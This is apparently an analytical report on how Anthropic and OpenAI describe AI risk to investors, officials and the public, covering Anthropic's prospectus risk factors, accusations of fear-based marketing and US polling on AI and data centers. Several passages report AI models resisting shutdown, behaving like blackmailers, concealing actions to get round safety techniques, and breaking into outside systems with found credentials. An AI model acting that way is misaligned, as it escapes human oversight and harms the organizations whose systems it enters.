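| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the students knew about the bias, the advisers exaggerated by another $4, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected the students to discount their advice. The students did discount it more, but not by enough, so their guesses rose by $1.33 and they earned less than students who hadn't been told.

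Judging coin jars is very different from watching a talk show, and none of these experiments tested a program owned by an AI company. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's openness about owning TBPN protects viewers less than it might seem to. Regular viewers know who owns the show but may not discount what they hear enough. Many other people will see only a one-minute clip on X and won't see the label on the show's homepage.

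## Do the companies tell specialists and the public different things?

They do, but mostly by leaving things out. The companies' technical reports and legal filings contain far more about danger than their commercials do. Contradictions between a company's current statements are much harder to find.

### Simplification, selective emphasis and contradiction

A company has to say different things to different people. A system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model, can run to hundreds of pages, while a commercial lasts 30 seconds. Some shortening is therefore normal, but if two of a company's messages on the same subject can't both be true, the company has contradicted itself.

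If both messages can be true, the source has used selective emphasis when someone who had heard only one would change their mind about anything important on hearing the other. Otherwise, it has only simplified. Selective emphasis means giving different audiences different true facts, so that each gets a partial picture.

Suppose a system card reports that a model ignored an instruction to stop in 3 of 100 tests. The company could tell the public any of these things:

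| Public message | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It nearly always stops when you tell it to." | Simplification | The system card adds a number but no surprise |
| "It works faster than any model we've made." | Selective emphasis | True, but many buyers would want to know about the three failures |
| "It always stops when you tell it to." | Contradiction | The company's own tests show otherwise |

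Two messages from different years may only show that a company changed its mind, and an employee's opinion isn't necessarily the company's. Vague statements pass the test easily, because saying that AI "could" be dangerous is compatible with almost anything the company says elsewhere. The test also doesn't establish accuracy, since two consistent statements can both be false.

### What each company said about losing control

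Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop or correct it. It's a good subject for comparison because both Anthropic and OpenAI had real incidents to report in 2026.

| Company and audience | Claim | Stated uncertainty | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to specialists, July safety post | Claude models got into real computer systems without permission in three incidents | Little about the events themselves | The organizations affected could, from their own records |
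| Anthropic to investors, October prospectus | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | "Could", with no probability | Past incidents, partly; the forecast, not yet |
| Anthropic to officials, February dispute with the Pentagon | Today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons | Limited to current models | Partly, by testing the models |
| Anthropic to consumers, July film | None; people ask who will hit the brakes | It asks questions and leaves them open | There is nothing to check |
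| OpenAI to specialists, July disclosure | An experimental model evaded safeguards and broke into Hugging Face | Little about the event itself | Hugging Face could |
| OpenAI to investors | No public prospectus yet | – | – |
| OpenAI to officials, February agreement with the Pentagon | People must stay responsible for the use of force | None, since it's a principle | Only by someone who has the whole contract |
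| OpenAI to consumers, films of 2025 and 2026 | ChatGPT helps with dinner, exercise and paperwork | None | Users can see whether it helps |

None of these statements contradicts another from the same company. OpenAI's films are the clearest case of selective emphasis, though how much the omission matters depends on what the viewer does with ChatGPT. Someone who wants a recipe loses little by not knowing that an experimental model once broke into another company's systems. But OpenAI has also advertised ChatGPT as an agent that handles a man's office work while he is across town. A viewer about to give an agent access to their email and files has good reason to want to know about the break-in.

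Anthropic's film mentions control, which most commercials don't. But it mainly conveys a mood, while readers of the July post learned what happened. Both companies gave the concrete facts to people who were already paying attention.

OpenAI's empty row should be filled in 2027. US rules require a company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before starting its roadshow. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and started its roadshow on November 10, exactly 15 days later.

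### Ninety-three pages of risk

Every American prospectus has a section of "risk factors", the things that could make the shares lose value. Anthropic's takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28% (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section in the prospectus of SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI before its own share sale in June, takes up 38 of more than 250 pages.

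In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the filing's risk section contains 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's 15,600. It would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. But Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not widely seen as a threat to humanity, came second with 50,400 words, so the length is weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually frank or unusually frightened. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, also said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a great many risks before going public.

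Much of the section concerns ordinary business problems. Anthropic might lose important staff or one of the few large customers it relies on, or it might order too much or too little computing power. In October it had committed to spend about $750 billion on computing. A week later the total was $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

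ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full the long, careful sentence that made headlines. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people inside Anthropic as well as to researchers, regulators and others in the industry. They fear that "sufficiently advanced" AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

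Anthropic reports a concern without saying that it shares the concern. The sentence attributes the danger to future systems without adequate safeguards, and it gives no probability. ABC's summary, that Anthropic says its products could pose an existential risk, is simpler and considerably stronger.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic is more direct, stating in its own voice that AI systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention, whether through errors in how people specify their goals or through "self-preserving behaviors". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out a related problem. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could damage the work meant to detect misalignment.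 Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover.

The most informative passages describe things that have already happened:

- Models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
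- The most capable ones have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons.
- People have circumvented the company's safeguards, which it calls "incomplete".

Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight, as Mills reported. The July post listed three incidents and the prospectus lists four models, which can both be correct because an incident can involve more than one model.

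Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules about which safety measures it must have in place as its models improve, sets extra requirements once AI has dramatically accelerated progress. On November 2 Anthropic added a new warning, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of that acceleration. This is important news about how fast AI is developing, and many people first learned of it from an article about a quarterly loss.

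### Why does it sound like that?

The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company therefore risks a lawsuit if it leaves out a danger that later materializes, but it risks very little by listing one that never does. 杨 likewise writes in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (roughly, "Anthropic's prospectus may list Americans' resistance to AI as a risk factor") that lists of risk factors both inform investors and protect the company.

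Legal liability helps to explain the odd wording. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it doesn't sincerely hold that opinion, or if leaving out certain facts makes the opinion misleading. If Anthropic wrote "we believe that AI could kill everyone", lawyers could ask who believed it, how strongly, and why the company was building AI. The phrase "concerns have been raised" avoids those questions because it states an indisputable fact rather than the company's opinion.

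Another legal risk explains why Anthropic admits to so many past failures. In 2021 an appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had described security problems as a possibility when it already knew of one. Since then lawyers have had good reason to avoid writing "may" about something that has already happened. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" covers both past and possible future failures.

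So a risk's appearance on the list is weak evidence that the company considers it likely. A statement that something has already happened is much better evidence that it did, because Anthropic would face legal risk if the statement were false and has no obvious reason to invent something embarrassing.

However, legal caution can't fully explain the passage on humanity's survival. SpaceX also sells AI and faces the same laws, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern times to go to such extremes. Anthropic's history probably accounts for much of the difference. Its leaders have warned of catastrophe for years, so leaving the subject out would have looked like an omission. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out before the filing that talk of extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic, since it helped the company stand out from its competitors. Including it in a signed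 legal document was riskier, but Anthropic still did so, in a much weaker form.

### Public opinion as a business risk

Anthropic also told investors that people's feelings about AI could cost it money. It wrote that a serious accident with any company's AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic's reputation therefore depends partly on how OpenAI and Google behave.

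The filing mentions public controversy over data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, particularly over their use of land, water and electricity. In a Gallup survey, 70% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. New limits on data centers would reduce the computing power Anthropic can sell.

Some of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing come from the company's own public positions. Anthropic warns that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also says that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in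 their contracts. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article also names Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk.

In its advertising, Anthropic presents its concern about safety as a reason to choose Claude. It told investors the same thing, but added that this concern might also lose it business. The commercials mention only the benefit, as is usual in advertising.

The warnings didn't stop investors from buying. They paid more than Anthropic had expected, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors may have dismissed the warnings as legal routine, but even one who took them completely seriously could have bought shares, because human extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Smaller disasters, such as an accident followed by strict regulation,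 should affect the price much more. In early meetings, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief about competition, cheaper models and a slowdown in building data centers, according to CNBC reporting that 杨 summarizes.

Investors also heard a more cheerful version. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei saying in the roadshow video that if Anthropic gets this right, "we can create an age of miracles". He then mentioned managing the risks carefully. The video is consistent with the prospectus, but an investor who watched only the video would not have learned about the blackmail, the break-ins or the incomplete safeguards.

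### Too much alarm or too little?

Mills called these the "wildest" risk factors in the history of share sales. But two days later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He wrote that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as mundane. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

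They disagree mainly because Mills compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

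| | Hubinger, September 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view? | "We" | People inside and outside the company |
| How likely? | Above 10% within the decade | No figure |
| Is there a solution? | No plan yet for superintelligence | Appropriate safeguards, oversight and security |

Hubinger was writing for himself, so his figure isn't Anthropic's official position. His statements and the filing can also both be true. But an investor who had read only the famous sentence would probably think differently after reading Hubinger's post, so this is selective emphasis. Mowshowitz is right about that sentence but less convincing about the document as a whole, because a company that only wanted to sound normal wouldn't have told buyers that its models resist being shut down.

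*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), published in Fortune, raised a different objection. It argued that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The filing does treat harm to people largely as a cause of harm to the business, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about risks to the business. When it discusses AI progressing beyond Anthropic's ability to keep it safe, for example, it adds that this could adversely affect the company. Developers already publish some of what Chakravorti wants in their system cards, though few people without technical training could get through one. No law gives the general public the right to sue over a mistake in a system card, as shareholders can over a mistake in a prospectus.

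The filing does make one promise with the wider public in mind. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. On the cover, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anyone can read the charter that contains this duty, but it is much harder to tell whether the directors have struck the right balance, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

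### The case against OpenAI

Critics have accused OpenAI of saying whatever suits the audience, and some of the best evidence comes from Sam Altman's appearances before the US Senate. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", a much milder warning than the one in his blog post.

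Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. His testimony was consistent with this, since extinction is a significant harm. He may also have been reluctant to sound hysterical in front of senators who were hearing about the subject for the first time. But the officials who most needed to know how serious he thought the danger was got the vaguest version, and only after Marcus intervened.

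His statements on regulation are harder to reconcile. At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most capable AI models. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to soften parts of its AI law, arguing that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" if companies needed government approval to release their models.

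OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the European part. Altman wanted licenses for powerful future models, and GPT-3 was far less capable than those, so the two positions can be consistent. The answer doesn't work for 2025, when OpenAI's models were much more powerful than any it had in 2023, which should have strengthened his argument for licenses. He was entitled to change his mind over two years, but he didn't clearly explain why he had. The White House had changed hands, and the new administration wanted fewer rules, so he may have been adapting to what officials wanted to hear.

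### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic gets similar criticism, much of it from people who share its worries about AI. In *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Mikhail Samin argued that the company's leaders had misled employees and early supporters. One of his main charges is that they gave people the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier by building AI more capable than any that existed, which it has since done repeatedly.

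Some published evidence suggests that the companies tell different audiences different things. In March 2023 Anthropic explained in an essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." A month later TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic was addressing both audiences in the same spring, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference.

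Still, both statements can be true, because a company can try to win a race while keeping its methods secret to avoid speeding up everyone else. *Core Views* also argued that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, so a careful reader could have guessed that Anthropic would build them. Samin relies partly on what people remember of private conversations. Anthropic's published commitments didn't include a promise to stay behind its competitors. On this evidence, Anthropic was guilty of selective emphasis. This was fairly serious, because some people chose where to work or donate based partly on what they thought it had told them.

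By 2026, Anthropic's plans were hard to misunderstand. In its prospectus, the company says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI, and admits that its models may then advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

Samin also accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of misrepresenting New York's AI safety bill. In June 2025 Clark wrote that its fines were a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, replied that it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. If Bores described his bill correctly, Clark's statement was misleading whichever audience heard it, and finding the problem required reading the bill rather than comparing what Clark told different audiences.

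Anthropic's recent behavior also fits one of Mowshowitz's complaints. He read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow its development of AI unless the rest of the industry did too, and he thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On November 30, twelve days after Anthropic set the price of its shares, Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay that short may not conflict with anything in the filing, but some shareholders must have been surprised, and this time investors were the audience that had heard less about caution.

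### Two forecasts on one stage

Messages sometimes differ for reasons other than their audience. In January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an annual meeting of business and political leaders. The moderator asked Amodei about his earlier prediction that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything people can, at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in many fields. He thought the prediction would turn out to be close. He also said that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months.

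Hassabis was more cautious and gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He expected programming and mathematics to be easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a chemist may have to run an experiment to test a prediction. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with the right question.

Amodei and Hassabis were speaking to the same people at the same time, so the gap between their forecasts can't come from addressing different audiences. They may sincerely disagree about a very uncertain question, and Hassabis's forecast may simply reflect his view of science. Their interests also differed. Anthropic needed to raise enormous sums from investors, who are more likely to fund something that is about to arrive, while Hassabis had Google's profits behind him.

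If two well-informed people can differ by several years on one stage, a similar gap between an executive's interview and a colleague's research post isn't enough to show that either of them is misleading people.

### The audiences start far apart

Even the same message can mean different things to specialists and the public. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults about the future of AI, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the 52-point gap is mostly a difference in how quickly they expect it to improve.

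The staff figure could be somewhat inflated. People who expect great things of AI are more likely to join Anthropic, those with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and many staff own shares in the company. They may still be right, since they see new models before anyone else. The survey asked about a benefit of AI, so it doesn't show how far apart the groups are on its dangers.

But it does suggest how short messages can go wrong by leaving people with different beliefs, even when everyone is told the same thing. If Anthropic says that "sufficiently advanced" AI could endanger humanity, one of its researchers may think of a model due in a year or two. Someone who doesn't expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may reasonably take the same words as science fiction.

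American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent wanted analysts to attach numbers to such words. Hubinger's "above 10% within the decade" may be badly wrong, but specialists and the public would both understand it, unlike the word "could".

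## Have the companies' warnings turned people against AI?

The companies' warnings have probably done little to turn people against AI. Americans' concern about AI rose most sharply in 2023, two years before the industry's best-known warnings about jobs, and has changed little overall since. The warnings may have added to young people's worries about work, but layoffs could explain those worries too.

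Critics of the warnings often conflate the claim that the companies warn about AI in order to sell it with the claim that the warnings have made the public dislike it. Either could be true without the other, because a warning can frighten people or fail to, whatever the company's motive. The claims are also slightly at odds, since making people dislike a product is a bad way to sell it, unless the people frightened aren't the ones who buy it. That is a real possibility for Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses.

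### Who says the warnings are marketing?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered so capable at cyberattacks that it let only a few organizations use it. Sam Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" on a podcast and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Fear-based marketing means advertising a product's power by warning of its dangers.

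David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the Trump administration's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025. Replying to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic, he said the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Crypto News Navigator reported. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit you, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

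Gary Marcus thinks the companies' recent calls for caution are aimed at investors and an angry public. In early June 2026, within days of filing for its share sale, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if competitors agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. A few days later, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development if necessary. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Marcus told AFP, in an article published by The Star, that the companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the backlash against AI. If he is right, the companies expect at least some of their warnings to calm people down.

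Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, has another objection, which doesn't depend on the companies' motives. She told AFP that the companies keep raising distant threats while the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint by the editors of *Nature* in 2023. The objection applies to talk of extinction or runaway AI, but much less to warnings about job losses, which Whittaker herself counts as a present danger.

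Sacks's charge is the easiest to compare with the record. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the biggest companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. In 2025, Clark criticized New York's AI safety bill on the grounds that it would hurt small companies, which would be odd if he were trying to crush them. But large companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation, whatever they intended when they asked for it. Kahn (2026) accepts this in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, but answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws.

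### Did they believe it before they had anything to sell?

The usual reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is that these people worried about AI long before they had a product. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote a blog post calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity. Amodei was the lead author of a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", five years before Anthropic existed. He left OpenAI partly because of differences over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

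This is good evidence that the worry is real, though the 2016 paper is milder than people sometimes suggest. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Even in 2015, Altman also had a project to promote. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who was already famous for fearing AI, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it. He thought not, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows Altman taking the subject seriously in private, but he was also writing to a man who would become one of OpenAI's main donors.

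An early belief that AI is dangerous also can't explain why a company repeats a particular warning when it does. Someone can sincerely hold that belief and still notice that talking about the danger makes a new model sound impressive.

### How could anyone tell?

Evidence helps to separate sincerity from salesmanship only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would warn about a powerful new model 80% of the time. A company that only wanted sales might do so just as often:

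80 ÷ 80 = 1

The warning then tells us nothing about which kind of company it is. Now suppose the company reports that its own safety measures failed. A sincere company might do that 40% of the time and a purely commercial one 10% of the time:

40 ÷ 10 = 4

Someone who had thought the two kinds equally likely should now think sincerity four times as likely as the alternative. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous for general release is weak evidence about its motives, because the claim also flatters the company. Its admissions that its models broke into other people's systems are stronger evidence. Actions that cost the company money, such as delaying a model, may be stronger still.

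The company making the accusation has since issued a similar warning itself. In August, four months after Altman's joke about the bomb shelter, OpenAI announced new safety controls, partly because its unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's rules, Kahn reported. If OpenAI's warning was sincere, Anthropic's may well have been too.

A warning can be correct even if it helps a company sell its products. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a warning is correct. The organizations with access to Mythos, for example, could see whether it found serious flaws in their software, and that matters more to everyone else than what Amodei hoped to achieve by announcing it. Nobody has published evidence on whether the warnings increase sales.

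### Warnings about work, and then fewer of them

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, later predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In April 2026, shortly after the announcement of Mythos, Amodei again warned of a possible "serious employment crisis". Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that Altman thought such doom-laden talk hadn't helped.

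OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, urged restraint that month, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." He was speaking a week after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house. Police found a manifesto warning that AI would wipe out humanity. In Indiana, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of a city councilman who supported a data center. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) describes both attacks. Lehane rejected the views of both the "doomers" and the optimists who expect everyone to be painting watercolors at the beach, and said the industry had to explain better how AI would benefit families.

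OpenAI's list of policy ideas from the same month had a similar tone. But it was also a warning, because it proposed remedies, including a public wealth fund and a four-day week, for an economy in which AI does much of the work.

By August, Amodei was describing AI as something that multiplies what workers produce, and Altman had softened his message in a similar way. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, connected the change to the companies' plans to sell shares. (Ma also wrote that Amodei had predicted the loss of half of *all* white-collar jobs. The missing "entry-level" makes the prediction far more drastic, and many readers must have met it in that form.)

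A more innocent explanation is that the losses hadn't shown up. Angelo cites a study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. US employers added 178,000 jobs in March 2026, and unemployment was 4.3%. But Amodei had allowed up to five years for his prediction, and little more than one year had passed, so these figures gave him little reason to abandon it. The statements are also compatible, because a company whose staff each produce twice as much may employ fewer of them.

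The share sales don't explain everything the companies said that summer. The companies softened their warnings about job losses but sharpened their warnings about AI that designs its own successors. OpenAI predicted in June that AI would do this by March 2028. A cynic could attribute both changes to the share sales, since job losses upset voters and self-improving AI may excite investors. But an explanation that fits both softer and sharper warnings is hard to disprove, which is a reason not to rely on it.

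### "A crisis of trust"

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei's warnings had contributed to the public's negative view of AI and the resulting opposition to data centers. He feared that this would hold back American companies and that the country would lose its lead. He also wrote that Amodei should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

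Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered in a long post on X on August 15. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI and called it a big problem, but he didn't think that he or any other leader had mainly caused it by warning about risks:

- The cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. Ordinary people distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspected them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".
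- A "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't help. Most people now found the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and what would work was "actually curing cancer".
- The fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

Willison (2026) reprinted this part of the post. Elsewhere in the post, Amodei said he had written roughly as much about AI's benefits as about its risks, and blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier. He also argued that being honest about risks damages public trust no more than ignoring them does, and might damage it less.

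Amodei has a personal interest in this answer, since it clears him of most of the blame, but it can be tested. If Baker is right, opinion should have worsened after the warnings, most of all among people who heard them. If Amodei is right, the distrust should be older than the warnings and extend well beyond AI.

### Which came first?

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the best time series for checking the order of events. The table shows the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

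| Survey | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | No ChatGPT yet |
| Dec 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | ChatGPT was two weeks old |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | ChatGPT spread, and company leaders signed a statement on extinction |
| Aug 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | Chatbot use continued to grow |
| Jun 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | Amodei's job warning was two weeks old |
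| Jun 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | A year of job warnings and layoffs |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The change in Pew's wording after 2021 can't explain it, because the first survey with the new wording gave almost the same result as the old one. Amodei's job warning can't explain it either, since it came two years later. Overall concern rose by 2 points in the year after the warning, which could easily be chance.

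The series is less helpful about 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the statement on extinction that May, two months before Pew's next survey. By then, millions of people had also tried ChatGPT, and newspapers had run many stories about cheating students and invented facts. The statement may have contributed to the jump, but a survey taken once a year can't show how much.

Some of the worry is even older. In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents agreed that robots or AIs may harm future generations, and 51% agreed that robots or AIs may harm them personally. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that these figures had risen to 75% and 59% by 2023. It is easy to agree that something "may" be harmful, so these figures are better evidence of unease than of hostility.

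Total concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The rise among the young fits Baker's account fairly well, because Amodei had predicted the loss of the jobs they were applying for. But the older group also heard a year of job warnings. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell 9 points. So people can believe the prediction about jobs without turning against AI.

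On jobs, Gallup has almost a before-and-after comparison. Its 2025 survey ended on May 12, about two weeks before Amodei's warning, and 73% of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. A year later 79% did. Even if the warnings caused that entire increase, they would account for only a small part of the belief:

6 ÷ 79 = 0.08, or about one in thirteen of the people who hold it

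This assumes the share would have stayed at 73% without the warnings. If it would have fallen, the warnings could have had a larger effect. The share rose 13 points among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%, so the warnings may have had more effect on them.

Other results fit Baker's view better. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that rise came from people who had previously been undecided, a group that shrank from 18% to 11%.

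Amodei's explanation also has a problem with timing. Americans' distrust did begin before chatbots. In Pew surveys, the share who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. But if people had just transferred decades of suspicion to AI, their trust would probably have stayed low. Instead, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. It then slipped to 27% in 2026. Americans also don't distrust all companies equally, since far more think banks do good than harm. Old distrust may explain why AI companies started from a low point, but not why opinion improved and then got worse.

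Most Americans don't know who Amodei is, so he alone is unlikely to be responsible for the whole country's mood about AI. He could still have influenced some of them, because many will have seen his prediction in a headline without remembering his name.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers has grown much faster than dislike of AI. In late summer 2025, 43% of Americans favored having one nearby and 42% opposed it, according to polling for Heatmap Pro, a research service. By May 2026, 71% were opposed, as Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reported, and by August 75% were, according to Common Dreams.

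In 2025, opponents and officials blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion, according to CNBC figures that Axios cites. In April, voters in one Missouri city unseated half the city council over a $6 billion data center.

Baker's argument requires the warnings to have made people dislike AI, and the dislike to have made them oppose data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) tests the connection between the two. It compares a survey from February and March 2026 with one from June and July:

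| | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |

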